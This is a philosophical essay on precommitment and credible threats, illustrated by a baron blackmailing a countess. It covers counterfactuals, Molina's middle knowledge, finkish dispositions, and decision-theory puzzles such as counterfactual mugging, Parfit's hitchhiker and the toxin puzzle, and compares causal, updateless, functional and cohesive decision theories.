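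The mistake is in the words "whether or not". The Stoic Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied that some events are fated together. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. If the patient is going to recover because a doctor treats him, it is false that he would recover without one. Likewise, if the baron is going to be dangerous at eleven because he resolves at 10:30, it is false that he would be dangerous without resolving. Compatibilists, who hold that people can choose freely even if determinism is true, say much the same about choice in general. They say the past determines what an agent does partly by determining the deliberation that helps cause it.

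Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, draws a distinction that the idle argument misses, between an outcome that is certain and one that your decisions can't affect. Neither implies the other. She imagines a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever you decide. The outcome is uncertain, but it would be unreasonable to try to decide it. You should take what she calls the fatalistic attitude, which means accepting that the matter doesn't depend on you and planning around it. Now suppose you are certain that you will marry your partner. The outcome is certain because your decision is certain, and it would be absurd to sit back and wait for the wedding to happen without you.

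"Deciding adds nothing" can therefore mean two things. The first is that someone who knew the baron's procedure and all his inputs could have worked out the decision in advance, which is true if determinism is true. The second is that things would have gone the same way without the decision, which doesn't follow from the first and is usually false. The critic tends to confuse the two when he says that agents can only carry out their code, although his own distinction between the procedures that run at ten and at eleven should have prevented this.

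Whatever one thinks of free will, determinism gives no special reason to say that precommitments are only revealed. An incompatibilist, who thinks that determinism rules out free choice, will object that the baron still couldn't have decided otherwise, and so isn't really the one who makes the difference. But the countess's payment also follows from her procedure and her inputs, and so does the drafting of any contract the baron signs. If the baron can't make a precommitment for this reason, then nobody can make a payment or a contract, which is far more than the critic wanted to prove.

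To deliberate, the baron has to compare what would happen if he made the threat with what would happen if he didn't. But if he is a program that can only output "threaten", the second case is mathematically impossible. MacAskill thinks this makes functional decision theory unworkable. He argues that to imagine that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, you would have to imagine a world with completely different laws of nature and presumably no atoms, which wouldn't help you choose between boxes. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that even the theory's supporters admit they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions.

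Demski offered a partial answer in his comments on MacAskill's post. He pointed to a simplified model in which an agent's possibilities depend on what it can prove. The agent is deterministic and will do only one thing, but it still has a well-defined range of possibilities to compare. There may be a fact about what the agent will do long before anyone, including the agent, has worked it out. The agent's deliberation also produces the act, so it is incomplete to say that the agent is merely finding out what it will do.

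### Predicting your own choice

Hieronymi thinks an agent that learned its output in advance would still have something to decide, contrary to the view that options are open only because the agent doesn't yet know its output. Suppose you predict that you will lose a match, based on evidence such as your opponent's record. You have answered the question whether you will lose, but not whether to lose, which you answer with reasons for losing when you decide to throw the match. The prediction and the decision both leave you expecting to lose, but neither can substitute for the other.

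She tests this with a story about neuroscientists who implant a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go, but the prediction alone won't make you walk. For you to walk intentionally, the scientists must also make you decide to walk, and you will base that decision on something you see in favour of walking, not on the evidence about the chip.

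Hieronymi uses a case of testimony to answer the possible objection that you can't be certain of a choice while you are still making it, or that any certainty you have comes from having already decided. Your best friend is sure that you will adopt a certain child, and you trust her judgement completely. You don't yet see the reasons as she predicts you will, so you haven't decided. As you gradually come to see them that way, you don't need to forget her prediction, and if anything your progress confirms it. The future has to be open in the sense that it depends on your decision, but you can already be certain what you will decide.

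If this is right, even a complete printout of the baron's program would not make the decision for him. It might show that he would expose the countess if she refused. He could believe it and still have to choose when she refused. Or it might show that he would keep quiet, when he would like to be the sort of man who talks. This would be one of Hieronymi's "unhappy" cases, in which you predict that you won't do what you would have yourself do. Her main example is Professor Procrastinate, who knows he will never finish the review he ought to write. Her advice is to find a strategy, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, or to raise the stakes with a side bet. The professor then plans around his future choice without taking the fatalistic attitude towards it, because he has found a way to change it.

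Hieronymi regards the need for such devices as a defect, an ordinary weakness of will. That description fits the professor better than the baron. Once the countess has refused, silence is better for the baron by 100, and he could keep quiet with perfect self-control. He needs the contract because his reasons will have changed by then, not because he will fail to act on them.

She also takes from Jean-Paul Sartre two forms of bad faith that tempt anyone thinking about precommitment. In the first, a person pretends that a prediction about himself has settled the matter and that he has no decision to make. A baron who says he is merely reporting what his code will do comes close to this. In the second, a gambler treats his decision to quit as settling the future without further effort. FAWS is not guilty of the second form, because he never thought that deciding was enough.

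Suppose, then, that the baron privately vows to expose the countess. He now has better evidence that he would do it. Whether he has also changed what he would do is a separate matter, and Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, has an example that helps to separate the two. You may take a box on the left or a box on the right. Yesterday a predictor put $100 in both boxes if it foresaw that you would choose the left, and $10 in both if it foresaw that you would choose the right. You are certain that the prediction is accurate. Choosing the left box would be excellent news, since it would tell you that you are about to get $100. But the two boxes always hold the same amount. If you think there is a probability *p* that you will choose the left one, you should expect to find

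100*p* + 10(1 − *p*)

dollars in either box. As you lean towards the left, *p* rises and so does the amount you expect, while the money stays where it was. Gallow's conclusion is that you control what it is reasonable for you to believe about the boxes and have no control over what is in them. He suggests looking at the choice as a better-informed onlooker would. A friend who can see into the boxes sees no point in your preferring the left one, and would think it a waste if you paid $90 for the privilege.

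Gallow defends causal decision theory, on which an act is worth choosing only for what it would bring about. Functional decision theorists would dispute his verdict if the predictor had run a copy of your algorithm, because they would say that the prediction then depends on your choice. But Gallow also assumes that facts about the future are as fixed as facts about the past. He still finds it useful to ask what an act would bring about, and his way of asking this works for the baron's vow.

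Suppose two barons both vow at 10:30 to expose the countess, and both would do it at eleven if she refused. The first is vindictive, which is why he makes the vow and why he would expose her even without it. An onlooker who knew this would say that the baron learned something about himself from the vow but that it changed nothing else. The second baron is mild, and would expose her only because he remembers his vow and can't bear to break it. Without the vow he would have kept quiet, so the same onlooker would say that it made him dangerous. If determinism is true, what each baron would do at eleven was already fixed at ten, before either had vowed.

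## Whether there is a fact about what an agent would do in a situation that never arises

Suppose the countess pays both of these barons. Neither exposes her, so the claim that a baron would have exposed her if she had refused doesn't describe anything that happened. But the claim has to be true if a baron who shows her his contract or his source code is telling her the truth about himself. Philosophers disagree about whether there is always a fact about what someone would have done, and about what could make such a claim true.

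### Stalnaker and Lewis

A counterfactual conditional is a statement about what would happen if something else were the case. The standard theory, from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, explains these statements using possible worlds, or complete ways things could have gone. On this theory, "if the countess refused, the baron would expose her" is true if he exposes her in the closest worlds where she refuses, meaning those most like the actual one.

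Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about whether two worlds can be equally close, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains. Stalnaker held that they never are. In the single closest world where the countess refuses, the baron either exposes her or doesn't, so one of "he would expose her" and "he would not expose her" must be true. Philosophers call this principle conditional excluded middle. Lewis rejected it because he allowed ties. On his view, if the baron exposes her in some of the closest worlds but not in others, both statements are false.

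Lewis took his counterexample from W. V. Quine. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If the two composers had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither answer seems true, but if Stalnaker is right, one of them must be. Stalnaker replied that closeness is vague. However we make it precise, one of the two answers is true, but we have no basis for deciding which way of making it precise is correct.

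Lewis has more trouble with a fair coin that nobody ever flips. Most people say there is a 50% chance that it would land heads if someone flipped it, and a 50% chance that it would land tails. These two conditionals can't both be true, so the chance that one of them is true is 100%, which conflicts with Lewis's view that neither is.

Suppose a baron would let a coin decide whether to expose the countess. On Lewis's view, "I would expose you" and "I would not" would both be false if he said them to her. On Stalnaker's view, one of these statements is true, but he can't know which. The countess doesn't need an answer, because a 50% chance of exposure is more than enough to make her pay. A threat can therefore work, and the baron can describe it honestly by telling her the odds, even if there is no fact that he would carry it out.

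The dispute does affect what the countess means if she tells an ordinary baron that he might lose his nerve and keep quiet. Lewis took "he might keep quiet" to contradict "he would expose her", so on his account she is denying what the baron says. Stalnaker took "might" in such sentences to express uncertainty, so she would only be saying that she isn't sure the baron is right.

### What God knew about Saul

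Free will is another reason for doubting that there are facts about choices nobody makes. Jesuit and Dominican theologians argued fiercely about it in the 1580s, and Adams (1977) reopened the controversy in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*. The Jesuits held that many human actions are free, in the sense that nothing logically or causally determines them, so they had to explain how God controls history. One of them, Luis de Molina, answered that God knows what every possible free creature would freely do in every possible situation, and arranges the situations accordingly. The Jesuits called this knowledge "middle knowledge".

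Their favourite evidence was a story in the first book of Samuel. David is in the city of Keilah and hears that Saul plans to besiege it. He asks God whether Saul will come and whether the men of Keilah will hand him over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and neither event takes place. Like a successful threat, God's warning leads David to avoid the situation it describes.

Adams asks what could make it true that if David had stayed, Saul would have besieged the city. There was no siege for the statement to correspond to. If Saul was free, David's staying would not have forced him to attack. Saul intended to attack and may have had the character to go through with it, but free agents sometimes act out of character, change their intentions or fail to act on them. Adams concludes that Saul's intentions and character support only the weaker claim that he would *probably* have besieged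 the city. That was enough for a prudent David to act on, but not enough to support the Jesuits' view that God knows for certain what would happen. Philosophers now call Adams's argument the grounding objection.

Molina's explanation was that God's intellect is so perfect that it knows with certainty what is in itself uncertain. Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, saw that this could not be right, because even God cannot understand more about something than there is to understand. Likewise, if there is no fact about what an agent would do, Omega in Newcomb's problem cannot discover one, however powerful a predictor it is.

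Suárez proposed instead that each possible agent has the property of being one who would do a certain thing in a certain situation, and that nothing else about the agent explains why. Adams could not refute this, but said he had no idea what such a property would be. He thought possible worlds were no help either. The world most like ours in which David stays might well be one where Saul leaves him alone, since Israel's later history could then go on much as it did. Nobody would conclude from this that Saul would have stayed at home. To get a sensible answer, we have to count likeness in causal laws and people's characters but not in later events, so the answer again rests on grounds that Adams had already found too weak.

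Adams was less comfortable with a more ordinary example. If you had asked a butcher for a pound of ground beef, and he had some, he would surely have sold it to you. Adams thought that either there was a tiny chance the butcher would have refused, which we normally ignore, or the butcher's character and habits would have causally determined the sale. Adams could not understand how they might make the sale absolutely certain without determining it, though he admitted that he was not entirely satisfied with either of the first two explanations.

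Otte (1987), in *A defense of middle knowledge*, replied that Adams had not shown such conditionals to be necessarily false. Craig (2001), in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the "Grounding Objection"*, went further and doubted that they need anything to make them true. *Craig On The Grounding Objection To Middle Knowledge* (2004) maintains that this leaves the objection unanswered. Even if Craig is right, his answer doesn't help a baron who wants to be believed. If nothing in the baron's brain, character or circumstances makes it true that he would expose the countess, he can't show her anything that would establish it. At best he could show her that he probably would, which is all her decision requires.

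### Running the program, and intentions that vanish

Adams's objection doesn't apply to a deterministic program, because the code and the workings of the machine that runs it provide the causal ground that he could not find in Saul's case. If the countess has a copy of the baron's program, she can give the copy the input "she refused" and see what it does, even if the original never receives that input.

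This is a better test than searching the code for a statement of what the baron intends. The program might contain the line "plan: expose her" and also a routine that deletes the plan and makes a new one whenever somebody refuses. A reader who stopped at the first line would be wrong about what the program would do after a refusal.

Philosophers call a tendency "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. C. B. Martin introduced the idea in 1994 to attack the view that a fragile glass, for example, is simply one that would break if struck. He imagined a machine, the "electro-fink", that makes a dead wire live the instant a conductor touches it. In reverse, the machine makes a live wire go dead when touched, so the wire is live while nothing touches it, but no current would flow if a conductor did.

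In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) thought that Martin had decisively refuted the old view. He added the case of a sorcerer who is fond of a particular glass. The glass is exactly like others from the same production line, but the sorcerer watches over it and will make it unbreakable the moment anything hits it. It is as fragile as the others, but it would not break if struck.

Lewis argues that the change need not be instant to come in time, because many responses are gradual. An electric current needs to flow for a while to kill someone, and an ordinary circuit breaker can cut it off before then. He proposes a more complicated definition of a disposition. Roughly, a glass is disposed to break if it has some internal property that, if retained for long enough after a blow, would combine with the blow to cause the breaking. The sorcerer's glass meets this condition, because it would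 break if it kept its present structure after a blow. Most philosophers now reject the simple view, according to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, but *Minkish dispositions* argues that Lewis's replacement fails too.

Neither Martin nor Lewis applies the idea to threats, but it fits a baron who sincerely intends to expose the countess and would reconsider once she refused. Suppose she refuses, and he sits down to write to a newspaper, thinks seriously about his own ruin for the first time, and puts down his pen. If his intention had lasted until he posted the letter, he would have exposed her, so by Lewis's definition he was disposed to do it. But it was never true that he would expose her if she refused. A countess who could read his intentions perfectly, and nothing else about him, would have paid to prevent an exposure that was not going to happen.

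The opposite case is also possible. A mild baron who has no intention of exposing anyone might fly into a rage when refused, just as the dead wire goes live when touched. He could be dangerous even while truthfully denying any such plan.

There is some dispute about how to describe the baron who puts down his pen. His second thoughts are his own, whereas the sorcerer is separate from the glass. *Unfinkable Dispositions* argues that nothing internal to an object can make its dispositions finkish, which would imply that this baron was never really disposed to expose her. Lewis thinks one thing can have two opposite dispositions at once, so he could say the baron was disposed both to expose her and not to. On either description he would have kept quiet, which is what the countess needs to know.

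### Situations that an agent's own behaviour makes impossible

Running the program also has a limitation, which a puzzle known as Parfit's hitchhiker shows. A traveller is stuck in the desert, and a driver who can predict his behaviour will take him to town only if he would pay on arrival. Once in town, he would no longer need the driver. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, another of Leong's posts, sets the payment at 50 and the loss from staying in the desert at 1,000,000.

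Suppose the driver never makes a mistake, and the traveller is a program that never pays. The driver has to know what this program would do in town, but a program that never pays can't get there. "This program is in town" contradicts the description of the case. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one could prove both that the program would pay and that it wouldn't.

One solution is to give the driver a small chance of error. Suppose he draws a number from 1 to 10,000, gives everyone a lift if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if he draws 120, we can easily imagine that he drew 1 instead and that the program reached town. Leong objects that an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from one that errs once in 10,000 times, so we can't necessarily infer how it would behave in one case from how it behaves in the other.

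He prefers to ask how the program would respond to an *input* that represents being in town. In his model, the agent converts its observations into a number that labels a situation, and its decision algorithm assigns an action to each number. The algorithm can assign an action to the label for "in town" even if no consistent world fits that label, and the driver predicts that action. This also explains how an agent can promise to pay in a situation that can't arise, since, as LessWrong's page on precommitment suggests, the agent commits to a response to certain inputs.

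That gives the driver a definite answer, but perhaps not to the question he wanted to ask. Leong notes that if a program that never pays observes that it is in town, it can conclude that its beliefs about the world are wrong. It might decide that the driver is fallible after all and act on that belief, in which case the driver would have learned how the program treats fallible drivers.

The baron and the countess can run into the same difficulty when they exchange source code. Suppose his program has threatened her because it worked out that hers would certainly pay. Given the two programs, a refusal is impossible. If she tests a copy of his program by telling it that she refused, it may infer that the code she gave it was fake and respond as it would to an unknown opponent. This problem doesn't arise in Armstrong's model, because the baron's program chooses a tactic that already includes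 a response to refusal. A program that makes each decision as it comes has no stored response to refusal for her to look up.

### Moves that a player's own strategy rules out

Game theorists face a milder version of the problem, because a strategy in Osborne's sense includes moves for positions that the strategy itself prevents. Suppose the baron first decides whether to approach the countess, and approaching her lowers his payoff by 1. If he makes his demand, she pays or refuses. If she refuses, he reveals the affair or stays silent. To keep the game to three moves, assume he always stays silent if she pays.

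| What happens | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|
| He leaves her alone | 0 | 0 |
| He demands money and she pays | 9 | −10 |
| He demands money, she refuses, he stays silent | −1 | 0 |
| He demands money, she refuses, he reveals | −101 | −100 |

Working backwards, we find that he would stay silent after a refusal, because losing 1 is better than losing 101. She would therefore refuse, so he does best to leave her alone. His full strategy is "leave her alone, and stay silent if I have demanded money and she has refused." The second half describes either what he would do if he approached her by mistake or what he believes she expects of him, depending on which of Osborne's interpretations we adopt.

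The economist Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that game theorists' usual interpretation of a strategy doesn't match how they use the concept. On his view, an equilibrium strategy describes a player's plan and the considerations that make the plan a good one. "Stay silent" is one of those considerations. It describes what the countess would expect of the baron if he departed from his plan and approached her. She would refuse him because she expected silence, so approaching her would be pointless. If Rubinstein is right, game theorists can explain why the baron stays at home without assuming any fact about what he would do after a refusal.

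Selten developed the mistakes interpretation by supposing that players' hands occasionally "tremble". If there is a 1% chance of a tremble at each move, a baron who means to leave the countess alone will approach her by mistake one time in a hundred, and must then do something if she refuses. Selten also assumed that trembles are independent, so the baron's first mistake doesn't make a second more likely, and the countess still puts the chance of exposure at 1%. She loses 1 on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so she refuses. As the chance of a tremble shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the solution found by working backwards.

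It is doubtful that the countess should treat a demand for money as a slip. In his later work on games, Stalnaker, who also defended conditional excluded middle, separated what a player would do from what other players would come to believe after a surprise. If the countess was sure that the baron would leave her alone, his demand shows that she was wrong about something. She might conclude that he slipped, that he misjudged her, or that he really would expose her. She can't tell which just from knowing that he was rational until then. If she comes to think the chance of exposure is more than one in ten, she will pay, and approaching her would have earned him 9. So even if this baron would in fact stay silent, leaving her alone is his best move only if a demand wouldn't make her doubt that he would.

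*Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) gives an example in which the first player can end the game at once or let it continue. Two respectable methods of reasoning, backward induction and one that treats a player's earlier moves as evidence of what she intends, both predict that she will end it. But they predict different moves for the second player if she doesn't. The paper concludes that it may be futile to look for a theory of rationality that settles such questions, and proposes to describe only the moves that players actually make and the beliefs on which they make them. In another example, two players choose the moves that a third player likes best, because they hold opposite beliefs about what she would do if she got a turn. She never gets one, so neither of them discovers a mistake, and she would benefit from refusing to say what she would do if anyone asked.

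This leaves out the difference between an honest threat and a bluff, though it may be enough to explain what players do. The paper reads "if I refuse, he will expose me" as "either I don't refuse, or he exposes me." A countess blackmailed by a baron can use that statement while she is still deciding. Once she has paid, both it and "if I refuse, he will stay silent" are true simply because she didn't refuse, whether or not the baron would have exposed her.

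## Whether an agent that never committed should act as if it had

A predictor may help or harm an agent because of how the agent would act in some situation, even if the agent has never committed to anything. Suppose that situation arises, and the agent sees that it would earlier have wanted to commit to one act but would now gain by doing another. Decision theorists disagree about whether it should act as though it had made the commitment.

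### Three puzzles

In counterfactual mugging, the puzzle that the critic raised against FAWS, Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Omega is completely honest, and you will never meet it again. Vladimir Nesov, who posed the puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), works out what a policy of paying is worth before the toss:

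0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

A policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. But now that the coin has landed tails, paying costs you $100 and gets you nothing in return.

Nesov adds that if you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refused to pay. But you first hear of the game when Omega tells you how the coin landed, so you could not have signed anything or even made a private resolution about it. At most you could have had a general policy that happens to cover the case, as FAWS thought he did.

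Parfit's hitchhiker does get a chance to decide in advance, because he hears the driver's offer while he is still in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the fare at $1,000 and the loss from being left behind at the equivalent of $1,000,000. Their driver is 99% accurate at detecting lies. If she is equally good at recognizing honest and dishonest travellers, one who would pay can expect to lose

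0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990,

and one who wouldn't can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Once he is in town, though, keeping the $1,000 can't put him back in the desert. A reader of *Precommitments*, a LessWrong post that retells the story, pointed out that anyone who values honesty at $1,001 or more would simply pay. That is true, but such a traveller has an ordinary reason to pay when he gets to town. The puzzle is about a traveller who cares only about his life and his money.

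The philosopher Gregory Kavka published the third case, the toxin puzzle, in 1983. A billionaire will give you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and you can keep the money whether or not you drink. The rules forbid side bets and anything else that would give you a new reason to drink. By the afternoon, whether you get the money will already be settled, so you will have no reason to drink. Kavka concluded that if you know this at midnight, you can't simply decide to intend to drink, however much you want the million.

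Suppose you would pay $1,000 to avoid the day of illness. The three cases then compare as follows:

| | Advantage, seen beforehand, of being someone who complies | Cost of complying when the time comes | Chance to decide in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $100 | none |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $979,010 | $1,000 | in the desert |
| Toxin puzzle | $999,000 | $1,000 | until midnight |

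The toxin puzzle differs from the others because the billionaire rewards a state of mind, while Omega and the driver want to know what you would do. If you could sincerely intend at midnight to drink the toxin, then change your mind by lunchtime, you would keep the million and stay well.

### Why it may be too late

Causal decision theorists wouldn't comply in any of these cases, because by the time they act, complying can't bring about the benefit. They can still admit that people who comply usually end up better off. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He writes that taking both boxes is the rational choice, but nearly everyone who irrationally takes just one leaves with a million. On this view, the predictor has rewarded people for being irrational.

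A causal decision theorist would still want to commit herself beforehand if she could. A contract signed in the desert would cause the driver to rescue her, and paying in town would not, so she sees no inconsistency in wanting the contract but refusing to pay without one. *Precommitting to paying Omega* (topynate, 2009) makes the same point about the mugging, that a rational agent can want to precommit to paying and still not pay when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a correct theory of choice should recommend its own use, whereas causal decision theory tells people to stop following it in future cases of this kind if they can. They report that some causal theorists accept this and think it rational to be inconsistent over time.

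In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and he behaves so wildly that the robber can see threats won't work on him. Parfit argues that taking the drug was rational, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational, even though it may save his children. He called this "rational irrationality". If he is right, it can be rational to become the sort of person who pays even though paying is irrational.

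On Parfit's view, an agent that never committed has no reason to start acting as if it had. The man's drug and the baron's contract are steps that change what each man will do, and the victim of the mugging has taken no such step. If he happens to be disposed to pay, Parfit can say that the disposition was useful before the toss but now costs him money.

### Keeping to a plan

Other philosophers think that having made a plan can itself make it rational to carry the plan out. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute person carries out an earlier plan because it was the best plan, even if she would choose differently if she were deciding afresh. McClennen argued that people who can't do this have to give up good plans or spend resources on devices that force them to comply, while a resolute person can carry out good plans without such devices.

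This kind of resolve need not work like Parfit's drug. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, denies that a decision triggers a mechanism that later forces the agent to act. Someone who acts on a past decision is still in rational control of what she does, and the decision seems to have authority over her. If so, a traveller who pays because he decided to in the desert is acting for a reason.

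In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), David Gauthier proposed a test for when to carry out such a plan. Roughly, you should go through with it if that leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The traveller passes, because he is $1,000 poorer but alive. Someone who drinks the toxin passes too, since she has a million dollars and a day's illness instead of nothing. A baron who has resolved to expose the countess fails, because carrying out the threat after she refuses leaves him at −100, whereas he would be at 0 if he had never made it. Gauthier accepted this difference between keeping an assurance and carrying out a threat that has failed. But it means a baron who is known to reason like Gauthier can't make a credible threat merely by resolving to carry it out.

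Resolute choice doesn't help with counterfactual mugging, because the victim has no earlier plan to carry out. Even if he had a general policy of paying, following it after the coin lands tails would leave him $100 worse off than if he had never adopted it. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) contrasts Gauthier's and McClennen's theories, which rely on plans or earlier commitments, with a rule that requires neither. An agent that never committed would need such a rule to act as if it had.

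### Choosing a policy before the news

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009. The agent considers whole policies, each of which assigns an act to everything it might observe. It picks the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything, then does what that policy prescribes for its actual situation. In the counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying on tails was worth $4,950 and refusing was worth nothing, so the agent pays.

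*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives the main argument for selecting a policy in advance rather than making a fresh choice after each observation. Making fresh choices amounts to following some policy, so an agent that selects policies can always imitate an agent that chooses afresh, which can't always follow the best policy. Judged before any observation, the agent that selects policies never does worse and sometimes does better.

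An agent that selects a policy after taking its observations into account won't get the intended result, so *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) prefers the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection". Someone who already knows that the coin landed tails would value the policy of paying at −$100 and the policy of refusing at $0. An updateless agent ignores the coin's result when it compares policies, but uses that result to determine which action its chosen policy requires.

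*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure, but nobody asks Alice for money. She draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob can't see her, but he reasons well about how she thinks, and he does best by stating his true belief. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will then lose a dollar. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she hides every card, Bob always says 50%, and she always loses 25 cents.

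An updateless Alice therefore hides her low card, giving up 25 cents so that she would do better if her card were high. People similarly refuse to answer prying questions even when they have nothing to hide, so that a refusal on another day won't give them away. This makes the mugging look less bizarre, although Alice plays only once, while people who do this usually expect to be asked again.

Functional decision theory, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes as a generalization of Dai's theory, adds the idea that an accurate prediction of your choice depends on the choice itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent who follows the theory doesn't need separate precommitments. Precommitting takes foresight and sometimes money, and they think it simpler to act as you would ideally have precommitted to. If it is rational to precommit to something, they say, it should also be rational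 to behave predictably as though you had. MacAskill's doubts about whether there is a fact about which algorithm an agent is running also apply to functional decision theory.

Parfit's robbery is a counterexample to any general principle of that kind, unless we call the drugged man's behaviour rational. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument really rests on how well such agents do. They think everyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed functional decision theory, and they find it strange that we would want to hide the correct theory from her. Parfit could share their hopes for the daughter, because anyone who loved the man's children would hope that he took the drug and could still think that it made him irrational.

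Acting as if you had committed sometimes means giving in. In one of their examples, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If her predictions are always right, she never blackmails a victim who would refuse. But if she wrongly starts the program against 0.09% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. A functional decision theorist therefore refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter, when refusing will cost $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, the functional decision theorist would pay. The countess had to make the same kind of calculation to decide whether stubborn barons were common enough to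 make paying the better policy.

Her verdict on the toxin depends on how the scanner works. If it detects only intentions she would carry out, the best available policy includes drinking, so she should drink. If it also detects sincere intentions that she will lose before it is time to drink, the best policy is to form such an intention and not drink, provided she can. Kavka's puzzle was about whether a rational person can form an intention like that.

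### Whether being unable to bind yourself is an excuse

The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended ordinary decision theory against cases of this kind. As Meacham reports, they argued in 2004 that rational people who can't irrevocably bind themselves to a course of action can be exploited in some situations. The ability to bind themselves would help such people, but lacking it is not a defect in their reasoning.

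One of their examples involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first piece is half the apple, the second is a quarter, and so on. He offers Eve all of them within two minutes by halving the time between offers. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss worth 10 to her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any one piece adds a little to her total and doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many. So she takes every piece and ends up at −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

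The defence, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for people who can't bind themselves. He rejects this because adding binding acts to a decision problem changes the problem. Telling Eve that she would be fine if she could bind herself only tells her that she would be fine in a different situation. He would accept the defence if no theory could do better without binding, but some theories can.

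His own example is cohesive decision theory, which tells people to do what they would have bound themselves to do. It chooses among complete strategies by calculating, for each strategy *S*,

value of *S* = Σ c₀(*w* : *S*) × u₀(*w*).

The sum runs over the ways *w* that the world could turn out. Here c₀(*w* : *S*) is the probability that the agent *initially* gives to *w* on the supposition that she follows *S*, and u₀(*w*) is how much she initially values *w*. For the mugging, this is Nesov's calculation again. Eve may stop after a hundred pieces, although she has made no plan and has no special willpower.

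The Binding Principle doesn't even cover every case that causal decision theorists need it to. Meacham imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. An agent who follows causal decision theory could bind herself at any time in her life, but nothing she did could affect the forecast. She would take both boxes and leave with $1,000, and she couldn't blame the result on being unable to bind herself.

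Meacham seems right that the inability to bind yourself is a poor excuse when a different rule would have avoided the disaster. But his argument is stronger for Eve than for the mugging victim. Eve's rule leads her, in her actual situation, to an outcome she can foresee and wants to avoid, whereas the victim who refuses ends up $100 better off in the only situation he will ever be in.

### Which earlier self

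The rule "do what you would have wanted to commit to" is incomplete unless it specifies how much the earlier self knows. In the discussion of topynate's post, a commenter called brianm endorsed a rule from elsewhere on LessWrong, which was to do whatever his past self would have precommitted to, given perfect knowledge and his current preferences. Read literally, this rule means he should keep the $100, because a past self with perfect knowledge would have known that the coin was going to land tails and would have had no reason to commit to paying. Another commenter reached the same conclusion, saying that in a fully determined universe he would want his past self to have bet on the side that won, so he would keep his money.

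The rule recommends paying only if there was an earlier self who knew how Omega's game works but not how the coin would land. The victim was never in that position, because he learned both things at once. Meacham considers starting from the first beliefs the agent ever had, but it seems arbitrary to favour those over her latest ones. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence, and also mentions the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation. People often ask him why it is reasonable to act on initial beliefs instead of current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means whatever ordinary decision theory recommends, the question assumes that his theory is wrong.

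That answers the charge of obvious irrationality, but it's still unclear what starting probabilities someone with no evidence should give to coins, predictors or offers of money. According to *Embedded Agency*, updateless decision theory has a related limit, since it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

The choice of starting point matters even more if other predictors might exist. One reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who is as honest as Omega but gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and will otherwise play Omega's game. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33.

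Another reader replied that a No-mega is no more likely than a being who rewards payers, so the two possibilities cancel out. Once Omega has appeared, you also seem to know which of them you have met, but a critic in the thread asked what entitles an updateless agent to use that information. If the agent compares policies using what it believed before meeting anyone, Omega's appearance shouldn't change its preference. If the appearance does count, it seems the result of the toss should count too, and the agent should keep its money. An updateless agent can consistently ignore both, but whether it pays may then depend on how likely it once thought it was to meet strange predictors, which is a weak reason to give away $100.

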